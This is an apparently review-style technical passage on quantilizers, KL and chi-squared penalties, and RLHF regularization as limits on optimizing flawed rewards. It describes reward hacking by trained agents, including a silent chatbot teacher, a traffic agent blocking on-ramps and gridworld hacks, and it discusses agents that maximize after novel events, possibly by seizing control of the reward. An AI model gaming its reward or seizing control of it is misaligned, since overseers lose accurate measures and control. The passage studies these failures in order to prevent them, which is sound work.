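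These theorems describe which errors a policy is protected against, but not which errors real scores contain. For a trading program, Taylor's assumption is easier to defend than the exponential one, because market losses are prone to extremes. The average of an exponential of such losses may be very large or infinite even when their ordinary average is small.

### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines KL regularization when the score's error is prone to extremes. The score is a proxy utility U, the sum of the true utility V and an error X, which can be positive or negative. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x.

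By their first theorem, if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to b/t, for some constant b. These scores add at least b to the average because each exceeds t. The KL divergence is at most about b/t times log(1/p), where p is the probability of a score above t under the base policy. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

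Suppose the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, so that its average is 1.5. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.01 brings the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above one million to 0.00001 gives the same average with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats, but a density ratio of ten trillion. This is the same construction as the counterexample to the KL limit, with the score in place of the unmeasured loss.

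No exponential tilt exists for such a score, because Z is infinite. The ceiling of exp(R/β) gives no limit either, because R is also infinite. A second theorem covers language models, which write one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if V is light-tailed but the reward is heavy-tailed, the reward can go to infinity while the true utility stays no higher than the original model's.

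A density cap of 1/q limits the average score to at most the average over the top fraction q of γ, which is finite whenever the average score under γ is. In the example, a cap of 10 gives a limit of 3.2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) obtains a finite limit with Rényi divergences of order greater than 1, one of which is closely related to chi-squared divergence. That result covers rewards whose tails may be heavier than exponential but lighter than any power of t.

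A finite score doesn't ensure any real improvement. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples its actions from γ, restricted to those scoring at least t. They suggest this as a model of a satisficer, and it is also a quantilizer, with q equal to the fraction of γ that reaches t. If V and X are independent and X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, with a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the agent's expected true utility falls back to the average under γ as t rises.

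For example, suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hidden loss X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1. The average of X is then 1.5.

| Threshold for U | Quantilizer fraction q | Expected U | Expected true utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 4.1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 14.9 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 150 | 0.03 |

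A mild quantilizer gets nearly all the available benefit, because most of the actions that a low threshold excludes have V = −1. With a high threshold, nearly every action that passes does so because of a large error, so the sign of V hardly affects whether an action passes.

Light-tailed errors are less harmful if they are independent of V. The tilt multiplies each probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so it changes the distribution of V as if the error weren't there. If V has no upper limit, its expected value therefore goes to infinity as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed errors, but if the error has an exactly exponential tail, the tilted distribution doesn't exist when β is too small. They prove a similar result for the agent with a threshold, provided the tail of X is light enough.

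Independence between V and the error is a strong assumption. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every value of V. Selecting for very high scores mostly picks values of V between −1 and 1, where large errors are possible, so the average V stays bounded as the score rises. They give the limit of this average as 0, but it should be 1, because the highest values in that range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why strong optimization against learned rewards has reduced true quality in other researchers' experiments.

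They also measured the tails of the rewards from two openly available reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF. One was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous.

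Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, they then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is far from the theorem's case, in which a policy gains reward with little KL divergence.

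The measurements therefore give no sign that the heavy-tail result applied to these two models. They are weaker evidence about the errors, which could have heavier tails than the total reward, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would rule out infinite scores, but it can make the score less accurate. If a trading agent's profits are clipped, for instance, all losses beyond the limit get the same score, however large they are.

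Even for heavy-tailed rewards, the theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the true utility might rise along with the reward.

### Chi-squared regularization for language models

Designers can often use data to bound squared error. When they fit a reward model to human judgements, for example, they can bound its average squared error on answers from the original model, and the bound shrinks as the data grow. The inequality for chi-squared divergence then applies. If the root-mean-square error under γ is 0.01 and a policy's χ² is 9, the average error under that policy is at most 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032.

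In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build a training method called χPO on this idea. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. For the exponential tilt, β ln w equals the reward minus a constant, so DPO can use the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model. χPO replaces ln w with w + ln w, which corresponds to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence.

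The extra term penalizes high density ratios much more heavily. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy's density ratio is at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for the tilt. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, so the policy gives a one-in-a-million answer at most 11 times in a million, whereas the tilt can give it about 2% of the time. The expected loss is therefore at most k(1 + R/β), a version of Taylor's guarantee that designers can calculate without knowing how the scores are distributed.

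Huang and colleagues' own guarantee concerns learning from a limited number of comparisons, n. It applies to any policy π* used as a benchmark, with average density ratio C = 1 + χ². If β is suited to C, then with high probability the trained model's expected reward falls short of π*'s by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). So if the data cover one good policy well, the trained model will do nearly as well as that policy. DPO's error can instead depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy it could learn.

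In one constructed example with n comparisons, χPO's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, while DPO's falls only in proportion to 1/ln n, even with the best β. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many comparisons with χPO, but n¹⁰ comparisons instead of n with DPO.

They also trained models to summarize online posts and measured how often the summaries won comparisons:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
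|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the margin of error with β = 0.05 and a single training pass, a standard setting for DPO. The chi-squared term helps when the penalty is weak or training runs too long, which is when a policy has the most opportunity to exploit errors in what it has learned.

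The guarantee has a large constant that grows exponentially with the reward range, and Huang and colleagues know of no data-driven way to find the best β. The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow a standard statistical model based on the true reward. That model does not cover a loss that the people comparing answers never notice, because collecting more of their judgements would not reveal it.

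## Untrustworthy base distributions and repeated decisions

A quantilizer's loss bound of k/q is reassuring only if k, the average hidden loss under the base distribution γ, is small and the bound covers all the agent's decisions together. Both conditions can fail. A model trained to imitate people may give some probability to dangerous actions that people would never take. And if a quantilizer can make each action up to 10 times as likely as it is under γ, it can make a sequence of twelve actions up to a trillion times as likely.

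### Butterfly effects

Small actions can have large consequences that nobody foresees. A trader who delays a sale by a minute changes which other trades go through, which might cause a bankruptcy years later. Taylor worried that most ordinary actions may be either very good or very bad for this reason, and that a superintelligent agent could predict which. Ordinary human behaviour would then have a large expected harm, offset by an equally large expected benefit. A quantilizer might cause most of that harm without producing the benefit that offsets it.

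Suppose every trade has a distant effect of +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability, and the desk's score leaves it out. The human traders' distant effects average zero, but Taylor's bound counts only the losses, so k is 500. The bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 5,000, which is useless because no trade can lose more than 1,000. The quantilizer could lose 1,000 on average if the top tenth of trades all had bad distant effects.

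That would require a link between the score and the distant effects. If the score is next month's profit and the distant effects are unrelated to it, about half of the top tenth will turn out well, and the benefit remains. The worry is more serious if the agent can foresee distant effects and its score depends on some of them. If the score is profit over twenty years, the agent will favour trades whose distant effects raise profit, and those effects may do harm that the score doesn't measure. Taylor left open how large the problem is. In Carey's terms, this is the case where hidden losses and benefits are both very large, and only exact imitation is safe.

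### When the base distribution is an imitation

Designers rarely have a formula for γ, so they train a model, called an imitator, on records of what people did to predict their actions. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that uses an imitator as its base distribution. Training makes the people's policy close to the imitator's in KL divergence, and a KL penalty keeps the agent's policy close to the imitator's. But KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the agent's policy can still have infinite KL divergence from the people's.

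In their example, people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the agent both take it with some small probability. If that probability is 1%, the people's policy diverges from the imitator's by 0.01 nats, and the agent's policy doesn't diverge from the imitator's at all. But the agent's policy diverges infinitely from the people's.

The imitator can make this error because its training averages over what people do, which penalizes it heavily for ruling out something people do but hardly at all for allowing something they never do. A density cap doesn't help. If the action has a hidden cost of 1,000, k is zero under the human distribution and 10 under the imitator's, so a 0.1-quantilizer could lose 100 per decision. Taylor's bound still holds, but designers who estimated k from the human records would think it was zero.

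Cohen and colleagues prove that more data hardly helps Solomonoff induction, an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the people it observes. Each model starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

For any model of the people and any simple event that has never happened, another model predicts exactly the same behaviour until the event occurs and near-perfect maximization of the score from then on. The second model's program is longer by Δ bits, the number needed to describe the event, the score and a target value, plus a small constant. The two models have made identical predictions so far, so past data cannot have changed their relative weights. When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore give near-maximizing behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can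 follow that behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

This bound doesn't depend on how safe the people's own behaviour is. More data helps only because it uses up the simple events, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could therefore imitate people until something new happens, using none of its KL allowance, and then use all of it on maximizing. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions that their huge datasets don't contain. The result is alarming if near-maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get them is to seize control of the reward.

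The theorem concerns KL divergence, but its proof seems to apply to quantilizers too. The key inequality shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᐃ times the probability that the near-maximizing policy gives it, so that policy's density ratio relative to the imitator never exceeds 2ᐃ. By Taylor's optimality theorem, a quantilizer that ranks whole courses of action over the same imitator, with q no larger than 2⁻ᐃ, must score at least as high as that policy. Cohen and colleagues do not state this result, which is an inference from their proof.

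A milder quantilizer is safer. Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the imitator gives near-maximizing behaviour only the minimum weight. A KL limit of 13.9 nats lets an agent follow that behaviour every time the event occurs, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer follows it in at most about one in 100,000 occurrences.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is a worse constraint than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that when designers limit this distance, only the actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the base distribution is the people's exact policy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the base distribution keep zero probability.

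### A teacher that says nothing

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a simulated chat, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and a trained agent wrote the teacher's. The agent's reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Its base distribution was Mixtral's prediction of what the teacher would write. Over a 256-token conversation, the agent's total KL divergence from that prediction could be at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

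The agents learned to stay silent as the teacher, because a silent teacher tended to get empty replies from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for the switch, and it stayed silent with moderate success.

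Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

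They then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

An agent that always follows some pattern stays within 10 nats of its base distribution if that distribution produces the pattern at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people do this, as the theory predicts, but the researchers did not count such cases in the training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the theory's claim that high-scoring behaviour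 is simple because it scores highly, since silence is simple whatever its score.

Both budgets allow much more divergence than a moderate quantilizer would. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranked whole conversations would diverge from Mixtral by at most 2.3 nats, so it could produce a pattern that Mixtral produces once in 22,000 conversations at most once in 2,200.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues recommend a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It considers every model of the people it imitates that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one model of the trading desk gives the index fund, shares and puts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.1,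 it asks a person what to do.

If the imitator keeps enough models, the correct one is very likely to be among them at all times. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the people do, so any limit on KL divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the people. The same reasoning works for a density cap. If an agent takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the imitator, it also takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the people, so designers can use the people's k in Taylor's bound.

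The drawback is a continuing need for human help, since the imitator may allow almost no actions while plausible models disagree widely. Requests for help become rarer, because the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, but the total number of requests can grow without limit. The exact method is also impractical to compute. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out a plausible model. They also acknowledge that an agent restricted in this way may fall well short of the best superhuman performance.

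### Quantilizing two games together or separately

Even with a trustworthy γ, a series of decisions can break the guarantee. Taylor's example has two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that amount, and γ is uniform. A 0.125-quantilizer can rank pairs of numbers by their total and pick from the top eighth, the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Alternatively, it can quantilize each game separately, picking both numbers from between 0.875 and 1.

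| Method | Expected total score | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizing the pair | 1.667 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Quantilizing each game | 1.875 | 64 | 4.16 |

Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under γ that happens once in 64 rounds. If the agent quantilizes the pair, it happens once in 8 rounds, so the expected harm is 8 times as high as under γ. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it happens in every round, which makes the expected harm 64 times as high.

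Density ratios multiply across steps while expected KL divergences add, but this is only a difference of scale, because KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio. A tight limit on either over a long series of decisions leaves little room to improve on γ.

Suppose there are 100 such games and the designers want an overall density cap of 10. An agent that quantilizes each game separately must use q = 0.977, which raises its average score per game from 0.5 to 0.511. An agent that instead ranks whole sequences of 100 numbers and picks from the top tenth averages about 0.551. The best policy with the same total KL divergence as this second agent, 2.303 nats, averages about 0.562.

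### When harm adds up over steps

Quantilizing each game separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each game. Each game then contributes at most 1/q times its expected harm under γ, so the expected total is also at most 1/q times its value under γ. Harm that requires both numbers to be high is not a sum of this kind.

Taylor warned that assuming additive costs can be dangerous. Suppose an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution γ is a fair coin. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and runs the bits as a program once it has collected a million. The AI could choose its trades to spell out a dangerous program. Under the additive assumption, it would seem at most twice as harmful as the coin, because each trade would be only twice as likely as under γ, but the whole sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

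An agent that quantilized each trade independently wouldn't spell out the program. Taylor asked whether some weaker assumption could permit independent quantilization while forbidding the coordinated trades. More ordinary harms can also depend on combinations of actions, such as a long run of sales that moves the market when no single sale would.

In Taylor's two games, the first choice doesn't affect the second. Usually, though, an action changes the situation the agent faces next. A cap on each step may then not be safe even if costs are additive, because slightly different actions can lead to far more time in harmful situations. The cap has to apply to how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. If none of these frequencies exceeds 1/q times its value under γ, the expected total of any additive cost is at most 1/q times the total under γ.

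Kosoy's quantilal control addresses this kind of problem. The best policy can choose each action from the current state alone. If the value of later rewards falls by a constant factor per step, the policy can also be the same at all times. The original algorithm approximated this policy to any desired accuracy. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, showed that an algorithm can compute it exactly in polynomial time.

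Everitt and colleagues take a different approach that requires no trusted policy. Their simple agent picks a state with a high reward reading and stays there, but in most problems an agent must move to keep earning reward. Picking at random among policies with high readings fails if many of those policies collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

Everitt and colleagues' general agent therefore gives each candidate policy its own non-overlapping set of rewarding states and favours policies with larger sets. Suppose the sets contain 20 states in total, one of them corrupt, and every candidate's reading averages at least 0.5 per step. The true reward then averages at least 0.5 × 19/20, or 0.475. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent must spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The method also requires an estimate for every possible policy, so they offer it only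 as theory.

The experiments tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goals, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, earned a true reward of 0.009 per step. A version that randomized each move according to its estimated value earned only 0.11 because it still spent most of its time on the false tile. The quantilizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold.

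Picking evenly among the four goals and the false tile would earn 0.72, so that result is about what the theory predicts. With only one goal the prediction is 0.45, but the agent earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers should penalize divergence from the base policy in how often an agent visits each state, not just in the actions it takes. In one of their tests, an agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step has nearly the same distribution of actions, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

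Almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement over the base policy. For any type of divergence and any scaling of the penalty, there is a problem where some policy improves the penalized proxy but lowers the true reward. The proof uses a policy that doubles the probability of a rare action with a permanent effect.

For example, suppose the base policy takes a ruinous, irreversible action once in 100,000 steps, and the agent takes it once in 10,000. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of ruin rises from 1% to 9.5%. The KL divergence averages about 0.00013 nats per step and totals 0.13 nats. In Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, the average shrinks towards zero as the action becomes rarer, but the total does not. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against averaging divergence over steps than against limiting the total.

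Their positive result applies the inequality for chi-squared divergence to the frequencies of states and actions. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 ensures a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain below 0.6 ensures none. In some problems the right-hand side can never exceed zero, even though a better policy exists.

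To apply the penalty, they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratios. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
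| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Penalizing actions prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it brought essentially no improvement over the base policy. These results use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't measure true reward would have no direct way to find that weight.

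Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of divergence are equal for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt. For KL divergence, this holds even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The researchers expected the two to differ once developers trained language models on longer conversations or with tools, where the model's actions affect what it sees next.

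### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on states can still fail if the best policy is as unusual as the harmful one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested this in four small gridworlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). For each gridworld, they trained a good policy on the true reward, a reward-hacking policy on the proxy, and a safe reference policy in a version where hacking was impossible. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above the other two.

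The weight on the KL penalty has to be low enough for the good policy to beat the reference but high enough for the good policy to beat the hacking policy. Suppose the proxy scores are 0 for the reference, 5 for the good policy and 10 for the hacking policy, and the KL divergence from the reference is 4 for the good policy and 5 for the hacking policy. The good policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 1.25, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 5, so no weight meets both conditions.

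The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked. Opryshko and colleagues turned the trained agents into randomized policies in two ways. Softmax favours actions with higher estimated values, while the other method usually takes the best action but occasionally moves at random.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
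|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Occasional random moves, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Occasional random moves, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the true objective is to collect diamonds, which earn 1 per step. A switch raises the proxy reward for rocks to 10, and no penalty weight offset that difference.

The test compares only three fixed policies. Training with a penalty might find a compromise that beats all three on the penalized score and is actually better than the reference. But the same conflict affects quantilizers when both the good behaviour and the hack are rare under γ. A cap loose enough to allow one then also allows the other, and the quantilizer favours whichever scores higher.

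Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which the agent predicts how each new experience would change its policy and rejects experiences that would lower its current estimate of return. In all seven of their tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method works without a safe policy to copy, but its initial data must be free of reward hacking.

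### Limiting capability with a KL penalty

When Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit on an agent's capability averts catastrophe, they mean a limit on how strongly it optimizes, since the agent in their model knows its environment completely. The limit is a KL penalty towards a uniform mix of the best "uninformed" policies, which are policies chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. The agent picks a distribution P over whole policies to maximize

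λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is that mix. The solution is an exponential tilt of P₀ with β = 1/λ. Both conditions for a useful guarantee are built into the model. P₀ is safe because the threshold for catastrophe is never above its expected reward, and the penalty covers whole policies rather than single steps.

The theorem assumes that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. Then, for any limit on the information that the proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy within that limit and some λ make the agent do better than P₀. This is because, when λ is close to zero, raising it changes the true value at a rate equal to the covariance, under P₀, between the policies' proxy and true values, so a little optimization helps whenever that covariance is positive, even if the proxy is very crude.

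The theorem doesn't cover every proxy that designers might have. If the covariance is negative, even slight optimization makes the agent worse than P₀. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a suitable λ or guarantee a minimum gain, and the gain may be tiny.

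## The KL penalty in training language models

Developers of language models adopted the KL penalty to keep generated text varied and natural, and to steer models away from outputs that a learned reward scores incorrectly. The second reason resembles the case for quantilization, but the papers that established the penalty neither build on Taylor's work nor claim a bound on unmeasured losses. Several recent methods for training reasoning models omit the penalty, and others keep it but repeatedly replace the reference model.

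### From melodies to chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought the KL penalty from control theory to networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but 63% of the notes it generated belonged to excessively repeated runs. They then trained it on rewards based on rules of melody, such as staying in key, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original network. The repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

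Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output diverse. They also distrusted their reward function, because hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". But they didn't fully trust the base distribution either, because data can contain biases and the reward was meant to correct the original network's faults. A quantilizer's designers, by contrast, need the base distribution γ to be safe.

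In a second experiment, the model wrote strings of characters that describe drug-like molecules. While designing the reward, the researchers noticed that the model could exploit it by writing a single nitrogen atom, or a long chain of carbon atoms that scored unrealistically well on one chemical measure. They fixed this by penalizing such strings in the reward, so they didn't rely on the KL term alone.

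*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the same idea to conversation. Nobody knows the true reward for a good conversation, and exploiting the available rewards can make replies worse. The KL term kept replies realistic and kept learning stable when the model could learn only from recorded conversations.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI combined the penalty with a reward learned from human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid. In the story tasks it was also part of the goal, because people judged the continuations only on style,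 so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) repeats the first two reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives only one reason for using the penalty in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which is to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

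Keeping a policy where the reward is valid defends against the extremal form of Goodhart's law, as quantilization does. But these researchers were concerned with where the reward model is accurate. Taylor's bound depends instead on how much harm the base distribution does, which can be large even where the reward model is accurate.

None of the papers on *Sequence Tutor*, GPT-2 or InstructGPT cites quantilization. Jaques and colleagues credit the control theory of Todorov and Kappen, and Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques. Ouyang and colleagues cite a paper on corrigibility from Taylor's institute, but their account of the penalty does not draw on quantilizers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) does cite Taylor's paper, as one of several general approaches to reducing overoptimization.

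### The penalty on each token

A language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the reply's density ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose the model in training assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a reply, and the reference model assigns them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The ratios are 2, 1 and 3, so the reply is six times as likely under the model in training as under the reference model, and the logarithms of the ratios add up to ln 6, or about 1.79.

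Training subtracts β times this sum from the reply's reward. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the deduction is 0.036. If the reference model gives a reply a higher probability than the model in training does, the sum is negative and subtracting it raises the reward. The sum's average over the model's replies is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

| Work | Reference policy | Strength of the penalty |
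|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, melodies | Network trained on songs | β = 0.5 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, story style | GPT-2, trained further on books | β adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | GPT-2 | β = 0.1 for news, 0.03 for online posts |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | GPT-3, trained further on human demonstrations | β = 0.02 |

These values of β are not comparable, because the rewards have different scales. For example, Jaques and colleagues deducted 100 points whenever the network repeated a note excessively. With β = 0.5, this penalty multiplies the relative probability of an excessive repetition by exp(−200), and such repetition vanished, as expected.

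Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. The program raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% per update. For example, with a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 10.5, β rises by 0.5%. In effect, this replaces a fixed penalty per nat of divergence with a limit on the average divergence.

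The penalty covers only the prompts used in training. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent this by raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. This sharply lowered the reward but didn't fix the problem. Mixing in further training on GPT-3's original data did. The larger penalty probably failed because the training program measured divergence on about 31,000 customer prompts, and the model could change little on those but more on others. A bound calculated from the measured divergence would also not cover kinds of prompts that training never sampled.

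### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and colleagues begin with a problem that would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If one text scored highest, reward maximization would train the model to write only that text. Nobody wants such a model, however good the text is. Even in translation, where one best answer might seem enough, a model that spreads its probability over several answers also gives users a measure of its uncertainty.

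In the Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is a prior, a starting belief about what to write, and the reward is evidence about which texts are good. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each text by the strength of the evidence, exp(reward/β), and rescales, which gives the exponential tilt. Under this interpretation, the KL penalty helps define the distribution the designers want, and training approximates that distribution.

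For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The reference model writes text A 90% of the time and text B 10% of the time. A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and B is certain to be. With β = 1, the updated model writes A with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%, the same result as conditioning on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.1, it writes A less than 1% of the time, as if it had been conditioned on the same evidence ten times. The Bayesian interpretation is therefore literally true only if β matches the scale of the evidence.

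A quantilizer also performs a Bayesian update, conditioning γ on the action being in the top fraction q. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can sample from an updated distribution by discarding unacceptable outputs and drawing again, which is also the simplest way to run a quantilizer. The two readings therefore differ over the goal, not the mathematics of updating.

On the Bayesian reading, designers want the updated distribution itself, including its variety, and would want it even if the reward were perfect. A quantilizer's designers want the highest true utility and limit optimization only because of the hidden cost c. If they learned that c was zero everywhere, they would let q shrink towards zero. If the reference model is dangerous, the argument for quantilization fails, whereas the Bayesian update is unchanged, and the updated model may be dangerous too. The Bayesian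 reading places no limit on unmeasured losses.

Korbak and colleagues support their view by comparing training methods. Maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model's output repetitive and less fluent. Methods other than reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence from a target distribution work about as well as KL-regularized training. The researchers conclude that the divergence accounts for its success. This evidence concerns fluency and variety, so it doesn't show whether staying close to the reference model also prevents harm that the reward misses.

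They acknowledge that their reading gives little help in choosing β. It also doesn't yet explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The square-root relationship does hold in the simple case where rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The exact tilt then raises the average reward by 1/β at a divergence of 1/(2β²), so the gain is √(2KL). However, this calculation describes the best policy for each β, not the path training takes towards it.

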